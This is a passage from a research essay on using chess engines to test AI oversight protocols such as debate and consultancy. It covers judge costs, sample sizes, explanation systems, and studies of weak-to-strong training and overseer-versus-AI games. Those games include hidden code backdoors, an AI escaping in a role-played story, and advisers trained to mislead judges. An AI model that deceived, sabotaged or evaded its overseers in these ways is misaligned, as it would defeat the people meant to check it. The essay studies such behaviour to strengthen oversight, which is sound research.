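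Maia was weaker than some of the participants, so this experiment didn't involve a superhuman partner. Yang explained that players would probably have let Stockfish choose the piece almost every time. That may be true of an honest Stockfish, but Yang's explanation doesn't cover what players would do if they thought Stockfish might be set up to make them lose.

Other researchers have varied the advice itself. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) gave some of its 68 recruits suggested chess moves and others similar suggestions with reasons. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), which tested AI advice in the negotiation game Diplomacy, reports that even novices didn't follow it blindly. Researchers could adapt designs like these to study oversight by making some of the advisers hostile.

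### Whether one more study was worth its cost

None of this shows that the field invested too little in engine studies. Ciancarini and Pareschi caution that a thinly studied area isn't necessarily an important one. Readers can check a claim of underinvestment only if they are told what the missing work would have been worth. By one workable definition, a field underinvested in a kind of study if one more would have been worth more than the time and money it took, given what researchers knew at the time.

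Suppose that a study costs C and has a probability q of improving a line of work worth V by a fraction r. It is worth funding when

q × r × V > C

In a hypothetical budget, a chess study costs $50,000 and might improve a $2 million line of oversight research by 20%. Success would be worth $400,000, so the study breaks even if its chance of success is 50,000/400,000, or 12.5%.

People who think the field missed an opportunity can argue that a break-even chance of 12.5% is low. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave weaker judges little or no help when the experimenters hid nothing from them. A chess study in 2021 or 2022 would have tested a difference in skill alone, and might have revealed this weakness in time to change later experiments. The break-even chance also falls as more money depends on the answer. If the line of work is worth $20 million, it is 1.25%.

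The sceptic replies that the real chance was even lower. The study would be useful only if it gave a clear result, the result held outside chess, and researchers changed their plans because of it. If each of these independently had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be 12.5%. If the chance that the result held outside chess were only 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5%, and the study would be worth $30,000, less than its $50,000 cost.

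Sceptics can find support for the lower figure in the proposal itself. Miller and colleagues wanted advisers for many different games, to see whether lessons from one carried over to another. They also worried that developers who had outwitted a chess adviser might wrongly think they were ready for a far more capable system. The formula leaves out the harm a study could do by encouraging this mistake.

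The $50,000 could also have funded another question-answering study. If that study had a 20% chance of producing the same improvement, its expected value was $80,000, and a chess study would have been the better choice only if its chance was higher than 20%.

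## What judges, explanations and fast iteration cost

Paying judges would use only part of the hypothetical $50,000. Club players are plentiful, an engine marks their answers for free, and a study large enough to detect a useful improvement needs a few hundred hours of their time. Cost helps explain why oversight researchers so often use language models instead of people as judges, but human judges are expensive whether they are judging chess or short stories. The explanation layer was the expense specific to chess, and its cost has fallen sharply since 2025.

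### Grandmasters and club players

There were 1,899 grandmasters on 2 October 2026, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Keren reports that Chess.com alone has about 200 million members. Many of those accounts may be idle, but researchers are still unlikely to have trouble finding club players.

Club players are the right judges for studying whether debate helps people tell good moves from bad ones. Their ratings let researchers choose judges of known strength, which is not possible with people reading QuALITY stories.

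Researchers need grandmasters to study expert oversight, for instance to test whether the best human players can still catch a bad recommendation from Stockfish.

Checking explanations also takes skill. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 to check 50 claims from chess commentary written by language models in *Hallucinations on the Board*. Pairs of players agreed on 73% to 91% of the claims. Checking whether an adviser's reasons were true would take several strong players, or a program for the claims it can settle.

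Zane, who organised *Deception Chess*, needed several people of suitable strengths who were free at the same time, and said that further games would have to wait until such a group was available. A judge who reads written advice about a single position can work alone at any hour.

### The early case for paying people

As early as 2019, Geoffrey Irving, a co-proposer of debate, and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that alignment depends on facts about human reasoning and bias that only experiments can establish. They suggested running debates entirely among people, with some standing in for AI systems, so that the research would not have to wait for better models. They acknowledged that people are slower and more expensive than computers.

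Irving and Askell also guessed that debate might help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers but worsen the mistakes of judges below it. Chess would suit a test of this, because researchers could run the same debates with judges rated 800, 1200, 1600 and so on.

But their paper also gave readers a reason to avoid games. They complained that safety research was often limited to simple tasks in video games, robotics and gridworlds (small artificial mazes). They suggested that problems on the human side might appear only in more realistic settings, such as a discussion of values in ordinary language. Someone persuaded by the paper could have decided against chess without considering money.

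Irving and Askell announced the paper in a post of the same name, where they said that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. So at least one leading company was willing to pay for human studies in 2019.

### Pay in published studies

Khan and colleagues paid their human judges $35 an hour. They recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that vetted them for reasoning ability, and trained them for a week with 24 practice questions.

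*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* paid participants about $16 an hour through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. To find judges with particular beliefs about COVID-19, the study collected 650 valid responses, shortlisted 158 people and chose 51. They made 448 debate judgments at about 11 minutes each, which comes to roughly 82 hours of work and $1,300 in pay.

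The closest published price for a chess study comes from Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. They paid 30 university students about $30 each to solve 30 puzzles, some with written advice, in sessions of up to two hours, or about $900 for 900 puzzle attempts. The advisers were all honest, so the students had less to think about than judges in an oversight experiment would.

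| Study | Human judges or players | Pay | Work per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 30 vetted workers | $35 an hour | 24 practice questions, then the experiments |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 51 people chosen for their beliefs | About $16 an hour | 8.8 debates of about 11 minutes |
| Cui and colleagues | 30 students, with Chess.com ratings up to 2000 | About $30 for up to 2 hours | 30 chess puzzles |

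Chess players cost no more than other participants in these studies. Screening people for a chess rating should also be easier than screening them for their beliefs, since researchers can look up the rating.

### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose that judges pick the better of two moves 60% of the time with one oversight method and 70% with another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists, and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't. The number of independent judgments needed for each method is then

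n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% target. With 0.6 and 0.7 this gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353.

Ten judgments by one person carry less information than ten by different people, because some judges are better than others. If each judge makes m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten judgments per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the requirement from 353 judgments to about 671. At 15 minutes each, that is 168 hours, or about $5,000 at $30 an hour. Comparing two methods requires a group of this size for each, so the study would cost about $10,000.

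Researchers could roughly halve this requirement by having every judge use both methods, five times each. A strong judge then raises the scores of both methods equally, so the correlation reduces the number of judgments needed instead of increasing it. The requirement falls to 353 × (1 − 0.1), or about 318 judgments per method. However, seeing a debate may change how judges think about the next position, even when they see that position without one. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each participant only one debate.

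Whole games take far more human time than 15-minute judgments. The first *Deception Chess* game occupied four people for two and a half hours, or 10 person-hours, and produced one result. At that rate, 353 games would take about 3,530 person-hours. If programs replaced the three advisers, each game would need only one person but would still take ten times as long as a judgment.

| Design for comparing 60% with 70% | Results needed, both methods | Person-hours | Pay at $30 an hour |
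|---|---|---|---|
| One position per judge | 706 | 177 | $5,300 |
| Ten positions per judge, separate groups | 1,342 | 336 | $10,100 |
| Ten positions per judge, every judge uses both methods | 636 | 159 | $4,800 |
| Whole games, program advisers | 706 | 1,765 | $53,000 |
| Whole games, human advisers | 706 | 7,060 | $212,000 |

Researchers could score each of the many decisions in a game. With 30 decisions and the same correlation of 0.1, a game provides about 30/3.9, or 7.7, independent judgments. This narrows the difference in cost considerably, though a game usually has only a few moments when bad advice does serious damage.

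These figures leave out training, which can cost more than the judging. If each judge practised on 24 positions, matching the 24 practice questions Khan and colleagues gave their judges, training would add six hours per person at 15 minutes a position. For the 134 judges in the second design, that would cost about $24,000. If every judge used both methods, the study could use 32 judges doing 20 positions each and would cost about $10,500, including training. Club players already know the game, so they might need less practice.

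Small effects are the greater threat to the budget because detecting them takes many judgments. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 65% takes 1,466 independent judgments per method. If each method had its own group of judges and each person made ten judgments, pay would come to about $42,000, not counting training. A ten-point effect is a reasonable guess based on reading experiments, where Michael and colleagues found a difference of that size between debate and consultancy, but it may be too optimistic for chess, where the judge already sees the whole board and lacks only skill.

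Recruiting enough grandmasters for some of these designs would be hard. A study with 134 would need 7% of all the grandmasters in the world, but one with 32 might be feasible at a large tournament.

### Getting reasons from an engine

Judges also need explanations they can evaluate, and a game engine doesn't produce any. A language model might, but for years language models could barely play the games.

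*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that played random moves. Most could not beat it consistently. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, did well enough to face a real engine and earned a beginner-level rating of about 758 on a scale based on Chess.com.

Part of this weakness had little to do with chess. Models without special training in reasoning lost 72% of their games because they failed to follow instructions, for instance by repeatedly giving invalid moves. When Kolasani and colleagues simplified the procedure so that a model only had to choose a move, one model's score rose by more than 20 percentage points. Still, a model that loses track of the board is poorly suited to explaining Stockfish's play.

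By October 2026, the strongest general models played chess like good amateurs or better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* estimates a Lichess rating of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on 32 games each. These ratings can't be compared exactly with o3's 758, because Lichess and Chess.com use different scales, but the improvement is clearly large.

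A language model that can consult an engine doesn't have to rely on its own chess strength to explain moves. Hebbar and colleagues asked language models to explain moves to an intermediate player, with and without access to Stockfish and programs that answer questions about the board. They split the commentary into small factual claims, such as that a queen attacks a certain bishop, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also one of the models tested, check them with similar tools.

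GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its claims wrong without tools and 9.2% with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 10.8% without tools and 7.5% with them. The true rates may be higher, because the checking model missed 21% of a small set of errors that all four human players had confidently identified.

Without tools, GPT-5.4 was close to guessing when it judged whether a move was good or bad. Once it had tools, it identified bad moves almost perfectly, mostly because it could read Stockfish's evaluation.

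The tools helped less with finding the reasons that matter. For some positions, Hebbar and colleagues had lists of the main ideas, drawn from expert commentary. The best model with tools mentioned 60.9% of these ideas, and GPT-5.4 mentioned about 44% with or without tools. An honest adviser built this way would often give true but secondary reasons for a good move, and its occasional false claims could make a careful judge think it was lying.

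### Whether the explanations help people

Cui and colleagues evaluated explanations by how well they helped players solve chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they took Stockfish's best move, its planned answers to the opponent's three best replies, and so on to the end. The o3 model then turned this plan into a short paragraph of advice. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with o3's advice and ten with solutions from a chess book.

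The score was Stockfish's estimate of the student's chance of winning at the end, assuming the opponent had picked whichever of the three replies the student handled worst. Students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with o3's advice and 0.531 with the book's. Perfect play would have scored 0.722. O3's advice closed 27% of the gap between unaided and perfect play, and the book's closed 33%.

When Cui and colleagues scored only the opponent's best reply, o3's advice scored higher than the book's, 0.604 to 0.573. The model seems to have described the main line well but conveyed less about what to do if the opponent chose something else. It also made simple errors, such as telling students in one puzzle to capture a pawn that was really a knight.

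This is good evidence that a cheap explanation layer can give club players useful information from an engine. However, the students had no reason to doubt the advice and did not have to choose between competing recommendations.

### Connecting a language model to an engine

Another approach connects the language model directly to an engine's neural network, so that the model doesn't have to rely only on the engine's moves and scores. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* describes QUEEN, a system that joins a small language model to Leela's network.

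QUEEN's developers first trained the connection with questions a program could mark, such as which pieces would attack a given square after a sequence of moves. They then showed the model about 15,000 positions explained by GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping only explanations without illegal or bad moves. At this stage QUEEN played at a rating of about 1782.

The rest of the training worked somewhat like a search. QUEEN explained the position after each of three promising moves, and another language model combined these explanations into one for the original position. The developers discarded the combined explanation if its line was illegal or if Stockfish scored it worse than the original, and trained QUEEN on the rest. After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating was 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess.

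QUEEN's moves are better than the reasons it gives for them. In a set of ordinary positions, 97.1% of its recommended moves avoided a serious mistake, but only 66.6% of its full lines did. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well each system used chess ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol gave QUEEN 2.76 and itself 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored its own work too high, but QUEEN's developers acknowledge that invented tactics are a weakness of their method.

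QUEEN's explanations also may not reflect Leela's reasoning. When its developers tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. They take this as a sign that QUEEN isn't just rationalizing Leela's choices, but it also means that researchers can't rely on QUEEN's explanations to learn why Leela prefers a particular move.

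An experiment with club players as judges may not need an engine and a separate explainer. A judge rated 1500 on Lichess would be about 1,200 points below QUEEN, so QUEEN could be the adviser itself. But QUEEN is not clearly better than a grandmaster, so an experiment on the best human judges would still need both.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes another system connected to Leela. In commentary on whole games, that system wrote a paragraph about critical moves and a few words about routine ones, while GPT-5 wrote two or three sentences about nearly every move. Commentary of such even length would give a judge little help in deciding where to look for a lie.

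Explanations still need checking. If a strong player spent ten minutes on the advice for each position, 671 positions would take about 112 hours, two thirds as long as one group's judging. Programs could check simple claims, such as where the pieces stand. The expense is substantial but far from prohibitive. It would have been much larger in 2022, when researchers would probably have had to write the advice themselves or pay strong players to write it.

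### How quickly researchers can try again

Researchers rarely get an experiment right the first time, so the wait for results matters as much as the price. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from language models. If a model takes ten seconds per judgment and 50 copies run at once, 75,000 judgments take a little over four hours.

A human study takes weeks. Khan and colleagues spent a week on training alone, and university researchers also need approval from an ethics board. If each round took three weeks after approval, a team could complete eight in six months, while a team using model judges could run one every night.

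Researchers have complained in print about the cost and delay of using human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes human labels as expensive and says researchers often have to collect them before training starts. Kenton and colleagues used model judges and left the comparison with human judges to future work. Michael and colleagues used human judges and told them the right answer after every debate, because they could collect only limited data and wanted the judges to learn quickly.

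A model can judge a chess position as quickly as a debate about a story, so none of this favours stories over chess. But weak models could follow quotations from a story long before they could follow a chess game. This probably made chess unattractive for quick, model-judged experiments in 2023 and 2024, although that is an inference from how badly the models played. Model weakness is less of an obstacle now that GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of Sol, plays at about 1822 on the Lichess scale, a plausible strength for a club player.

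But quick results from model judges can mislead. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly failed to help weaker models. Cui and colleagues found a similar mismatch in chess. When they counted the opponent's three best replies, people gained more from the book's advice and o3 gained more from the advice it had written. A team that used o3 to choose between the two kinds of advice would have picked the one that helped people less. Model judges are good for discarding designs that plainly don't work, but the final comparison needs human judges.

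Experiments with engines can be slow too. Keren used more than a month of computing time on a 32-core server to find the best moments to give three pieces of engine advice per game. He hopes to test people eventually, but says the number of games required makes that logistically difficult. Like Zane's trouble with schedules, this is a documented obstacle to studying whole games, and experiments on single positions would mostly avoid it.

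### What funders wanted

The role of funding is less well documented. Grant-makers who doubted that chess results would carry over might have preferred language models, and researchers might have avoided chess because they expected this reaction, but these are only plausible guesses. OpenAI's search for social scientists in 2019 shows some demand for human studies, but not for studies of games.

Judges for a first study on single positions would have cost $5,000 to $10,000, which an established group could probably have paid from its existing budget. A shortage of money is therefore a weak explanation for why no group ran one. Showing that funders discouraged such work would require calls for proposals that ruled out games, or applications that funders rejected for using them.

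## Whether findings from a board game carry over to general AI systems

A study of single chess positions takes few resources, but nobody needs better supervision of chess programs. Oversight researchers want findings that hold for AI systems that write software or give medical advice, and whether chess findings would is the most disputed question in the debate over engines. Sceptics expect the results to depend on the subject, since chess has a win signal and players can test a disputed move by playing on. Supporters expect the gap in skill to shape the results, because someone who can't follow an expert's argument has much the same problem in any subject.

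### What would have to carry over

A developer choosing between two protocols needs only their ranking to carry over, so that if debate beats consultancy in chess, it also does in medicine. Someone deciding whether a protocol is safe enough to rely on also needs the size of the benefit to carry over. A gain of ten percentage points in chess would do little to justify relying on the protocol in medicine if the gain there were only one point.

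Learning how an oversight protocol fails in a board game may be useful even if the same failure only sometimes occurs elsewhere. Suppose chess judges stop questioning an adviser after a few good suggestions. Researchers could then look for the same habit in people who review code written by AI, though those reviewers might turn out to be more careful than the chess judges.

The best available evidence comes from three studies that each ran one procedure on several kinds of task. Only one of them included chess.

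### The same training on three kinds of task

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' answers to chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions and a reward-modelling task (predicting which chatbot replies people prefer). The share of the performance gap that the strong models recovered differed sharply between the three types of task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student grew | Best remedy |
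|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even at the largest gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% at small gaps | Fell | Training through a chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low | Extra training on text without preference labels |

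Findings from one task did not always hold on another. Larger students made better use of weak supervision on the language questions but worse use of it in chess. A chain of intermediate models, in which each model learns from the one below it, helped with the chess puzzles, but in preliminary tests it helped only slightly with the language questions and not at all with reward modelling.

The remedy for the language questions was to reward the student for keeping its own answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a follow-up, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several methods, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

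Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Although it is a language task, the other language tasks were a poor guide to it. The chess puzzles would have been a better warning about large gaps, because the weakest supervisors achieved very little there too.

The subject matter may not explain all of these differences. In chess, the student had to write out a move, whereas the other tasks offered two options. The supervisors for the language questions also gave the student probabilities, which reflected their confidence, while the chess supervisors gave only a single move. Chess puzzles with two candidate moves and a probability for each might have given results closer to those for the language questions.

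### Whether overseers keep up as models improve

Engels and colleagues compared four games in which one language model tries to catch or resist another. They called the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. As in chess, the difference between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's gives the Guard's chance of winning.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected the relationship to have a flat stretch at each end and a slope between them. A model that is too weak to understand the game gains nothing from being slightly more capable. Above that level, its rating rises with its general ability until it plays as well as the game allows, as an adult does at noughts and crosses. Further ability then doesn't raise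 its rating.

As both sides improve, the role whose rating rises faster with general ability gains an advantage. If that role is the Houdini, oversight becomes harder even if the gap in general ability between the two sides stays the same.

Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each have a 49% chance overall. For each game, they calculated which number of steps gave the best chance of success and estimated that chance for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

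| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret killer | 13.5% | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer of two | 51.7% | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | The attacker improves faster than the inspector |
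| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | The overseer improves, the AI hardly changes |

A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, so the estimate of 51.7% for Debate means that the debate was almost no help at this gap, even though Debate looks far safer than the other games. The percentages for the other games also depend on their rules, and a version of Mafia with two killers would give different numbers. The last column is a better basis for comparison, and it shows that progress can favour either side.

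The estimates are also extrapolations. The models' scores on Chatbot Arena ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap Engels and colleagues could have observed was 274 points. The 400-point figures depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond that range. Arena scores also measure voters' preferences between chatbots, so a 400-point gap between chatbots isn't equivalent to a 400-point gap in chess ratings.

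Even a single game's results can be misread. More capable models succeeded more often at Backdoor Code because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker ones. The experiment therefore mainly showed that more capable models are better at programming, although the success rates alone might suggest that they are better at hiding things.

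Judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of the four sets of debate questions but stayed mostly flat on the fourth, which consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Each set contributed only 20 questions, so some of the difference between sets could be noise.

### Debate's advantage by type of task

Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks provide the most direct evidence about whether a ranking of protocols carries over from one subject to another. The results are encouraging, since debate beat consultancy on all nine when the experimenters assigned the answers.

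The ranking of debate and consultancy changed when advisers chose which answer to defend. On the reading tasks, where the judge couldn't see the article, consultants chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did better with a consultant. The ranking had held across subjects, but it depended on how the advisers got their answers. A chess study that assigned good and bad moves at random could likewise produce a ranking that doesn't hold when advisers choose which move to defend.

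The benefit of debate over answering alone depended on the task and the judge. In the closed tasks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
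| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, also the debater | Better | Worse |

Chess resembles the closed tasks, since both players can see the whole board. The table gives reason to expect debate to help some club players only a little and beginners not at all. If that happened, it would be evidence that the pattern holds for gaps in skill generally and not just for the questions Kenton and colleagues chose. If debate helped club players a lot, researchers would have to ask what made chess different.

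Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of those, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of those, the outcome depended on an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favor, and one could not be settled without outside information.

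A chess study could probably reproduce the failure in the logic puzzles, where the judge hears the refutation but can't use it. One reader had much the same difficulty with Willis's second position. Chess can't reproduce arguments over ambiguous wording, because a position has only one meaning, so anyone who relied on chess alone would miss that kind of failure.

### What a single testbed leaves unknown

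All this variation makes any single subject a weak basis for prediction, including reading comprehension. The problem can be put in numbers. Suppose that debate's true benefit varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of τ. After measuring it perfectly in k subjects and taking the average, a researcher who predicts the benefit in another subject will typically be wrong by about

τ × √(1 + 1/k)

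If τ is 8 percentage points, the typical error is 11.3 points for a prediction based on one subject and 8.8 for one based on five. Collecting more judgments in the same subject doesn't reduce this error. A researcher with only one subject also can't estimate τ, so they don't know how far off the prediction might be.

The formula assumes that the new subject is no more unusual than those already studied. This is doubtful for the systems that matter most, which may be more capable than anything available for testing. The same doubt applies to QuALITY as much as to chess. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the strong link Khan and colleagues had found between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy would not hold reliably outside QuALITY.

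A first study of chess would probably teach researchers more about how findings vary between subjects than a sixth set of reading questions would, because chess differs more from what they have already tried. This is a reason to study chess alongside other subjects, but not to replace them with it.

### Small edges or rare blunders

Even within chess, it isn't obvious what kind of skill an overseer would be judging. Muireall, a LessWrong user in the Deception Chess discussion, asked whether strong players win by making slightly better moves throughout the game or by avoiding occasional disasters. Muireall's impression was that a game's worst move explains the result better than the average quality of the moves.

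Playing strength ranges from a rating of about 800 for a novice to 3500 for the best engines. A player rated 300 points above another can expect to score about 0.85 per game, which is enough to tell the two apart reasonably well. The range therefore contains nine or ten levels, with players at each level reliably beating those one level below.

Suppose that a game consists of 30 contests, one for each move, and that the player who does better overall wins. The stronger player's total advantage over the game is 30 times the advantage on one move, but the effect of luck is only about 5.5 times as large (the square root of 30), because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A whole game therefore separates players about 5.5 times as clearly as one move does, so a gap of ten levels over a game is a gap of only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, levels on a single move.

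A 300-point rating lead over a whole game would shrink to about 55 points on a single move, which is an expected score of 0.58. Someone who saw one recommendation from each of two advisers a level apart would often pick the wrong adviser, even with perfect judgment. People's mistakes in judging the recommendations would make the choice harder.

If rare blunders decide games, the judge's task is different. Suppose one player blunders on 1% of moves and another on 5%, and a single blunder loses the game. The first player gets through 30 moves without a blunder 74% of the time, and the second 21% of the time. But in any one position, there is a 94% chance that neither would blunder. A judge who saw a random position would therefore usually have no blunder to find, while one who saw a critical position could learn almost as much as from a whole game.

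Chess probably combines the two. Keren's experiment on cheating points towards rare decisive moments, since three well-timed engine moves helped far more than five at random times. *A chess training app for imitation learning* suggests that the differences between moves can also be small. The app asks users to compare two moves, which typically differed by 0.441 in win rate in the lowest rating band and by 0.065 in the band from 2400 to 2800. Strong players can apparently work with much smaller differences than beginners can, although the difficulty of a pair also depends on how deep a search is needed to see the difference.

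The distinction affects which results carry over, because sabotage in other work can also rely on either one decisive flaw or many small ones. Findings from critical chess positions would be more likely to apply to a saboteur who hides one backdoor in a large program than to an adviser who steers a research project towards a series of slightly worse experiments.

### The ladder of engines

Muireall proposed an experiment with no lies or verbal explanations. A player finds an engine of about their own strength and plays many games with its help to establish a rating for the pair. The player then repeats this with stronger engines, each within a level of the last.

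Next, the player gets advice from two engines without knowing which is stronger. In one version they see only each engine's best move and its score, and in another they also see the lines of play. In the least restricted version they can use the engines however they like, even playing them against each other while their own clock runs. The player then repeats the experiment with other pairs of engines.

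Muireall expected the player's rating with two advisers to fall between the ratings with each adviser alone. A player who could identify the better engine would come close to the higher rating. A player who was guessing would be about halfway between the two if small advantages decide games, and closer to the lower rating if blunders do. In the example above, someone who followed each adviser half the time would blunder on 3% of moves and get through 30 moves without a blunder 40% of the time, which is below the midpoint of 48%.

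The main aim was to see how the gap in strength between the advisers trades off against the gap between both of them and the player. The player might find it easier to tell an engine rated 1800 from one rated 2100 than one rated 2700 from one rated 3300, even though the second gap is twice as large. There might also be a level above which the player can only guess.

One practical difficulty was that strong players draw more often, which makes it hard to tell whether a player missed a difference or there was little difference to see. Another was that weak engines make mistakes that people wouldn't. Muireall suggested that a program with a weak engine could stand in for the player, and the manager programs that Shoresh and Loewenstein later built played a similar role.

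Muireall had little motivation to run the experiment, believing that no answer would be informative enough to "shift anyone on more important questions". That is a serious objection if the question is how dangerous advanced AI will be, since someone who expects AI systems to overpower people is unlikely to change their mind because a club player could or couldn't tell two engines apart. But for a group choosing between debate and consultancy, finding a limit to what club players can recognize might affect which judges it recruits or whether it lets advisers show their analysis.

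### A lesson from Stockfish that did not last

A queen-odds experiment, in which the stronger side starts without its queen, shows how an engine's result can mislead. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the blogger titotal, asked how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up before an amateur could win. titotal, who was rated about 1100, estimated the chance of winning an even game at one in 1.3 million. titotal could win with enough extra pieces, although one match-up took about 20 games to reach a draw and another 30 to reach a win.

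Some people argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would defeat humanity however few resources it started with. titotal's post argues that the same reasoning implies Stockfish could reliably beat an amateur when starting without its queen, and that the experiment showed it couldn't.

Commenters on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that Stockfish wasn't built for such games. It assumes its opponent will find the best reply, so it won't set a trap that a strong player would see through, even when an amateur would probably fall into it. Its developers had also tuned it on ordinary games, where neither side starts without a queen. One commenter suggested using records of online games to build an engine that exploited human weaknesses.

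Leela's developers and volunteers later produced such an engine, LeelaQueenOdds, trained against a model of strong human players. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reported that at three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, people needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even with it when it played White and 2607 when it played Black. On the same scale, titotal was rated about 1200.

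Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test for people, in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. The organiser offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game series. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. After the organiser allowed slightly more time, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with an overall score of 20 to 14.

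These were fast games, and the Leela Chess Zero project expects the bot's results to get noticeably worse as players get more time. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that records of odds games are also biased in Leela's favour, because people who win consistently tend to stop or choose harder odds, while those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela also plays quickly, and people may copy its speed. Even so, an amateur rated 1200 would have little chance against the new engine in a fast game.

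The new results undermine the generalization from Stockfish to superhuman systems. The original experiment measured how one program played when its design didn't suit the task, and the games couldn't have revealed how much that mattered. The new results don't show that a powerful AI could overcome any shortage of resources. Several commenters had also objected that chess odds reveal almost nothing about a conflict in the real world, and better play by an engine doesn't resolve that objection.

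In one commenter's experience, KataGo on a home computer could give the best players three or four handicap stones and still have an even game. A KataGo developer explained that its training includes some games in which one side searches up to eight times as much as the other. The stronger side learns to seek positions where the weaker side is likely to make mistakes.

Researchers could make titotal's mistake in an oversight study by using Stockfish as a hostile adviser. Stockfish can supply bad moves, but it wasn't designed to find ones that a club player will believe. If judges caught most of them, researchers would learn only that people can resist an adviser that wasn't designed to fool them. Language-model studies can have the same problem when the model is bad at deceiving people, as GPT-4 was in 2023.

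### What result would settle the matter

The most convincing evidence would come from predicting results in a new subject. Researchers could compare the same protocols in chess and on QuALITY, then write down what each set of results implies for a third subject before testing it. The third subject should have reliable answers and a gap in skill between advisers and judges, as in finding a planted error in a mathematical proof. In each subject, the advisers should be trained to mislead the judges they face.

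If the chess results predicted the new results better than the QuALITY results did, supporters would have strong evidence that a gap in skill matters more than the subject. If the QuALITY results predicted them as well or better, sceptics could reasonably say that chess had added nothing. The answer could also be mixed, with judges failing in the same way in chess and mathematics but debate helping by completely different amounts.

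A matching order would be weak evidence with only two protocols, because it would happen by chance half the time. Five protocols can be ordered in 120 ways, so an exact match would be unlikely to happen by chance.

Opposite rankings in chess and another subject would also need careful interpretation, because they could arise by chance. Suppose that one protocol gives 65% accuracy and another 60% in both subjects, so that the ranking carries over. With 350 independent judgments per protocol in each subject, the two studies would still produce opposite rankings about one time in six. Researchers would need larger samples, or protocols that differ more in accuracy, before they could attribute the difference to chess.

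Researchers could also answer Muireall's objection by stating beforehand which protocol they would drop, or which judges they would stop using, if the chess results predicted the new results well. If they couldn't name a change, Muireall's reason for not running the experiment would apply to theirs too.

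## What a well-designed program would require

To meet the objections, a chess research program would measure how well human judges tell good advice from bad in positions where an engine can supply the answer but the judges can't work it out themselves. Most of its parts come from published work. Any choice below without a named source, including the cut-offs, budget and stopping rules, is a new and untested suggestion.

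### One position and two moves

In each trial, the judge sees a position and two candidate moves and gives the probability that each is the better move. The trials use isolated positions instead of whole games, as Willis and other LessWrong users suggested.

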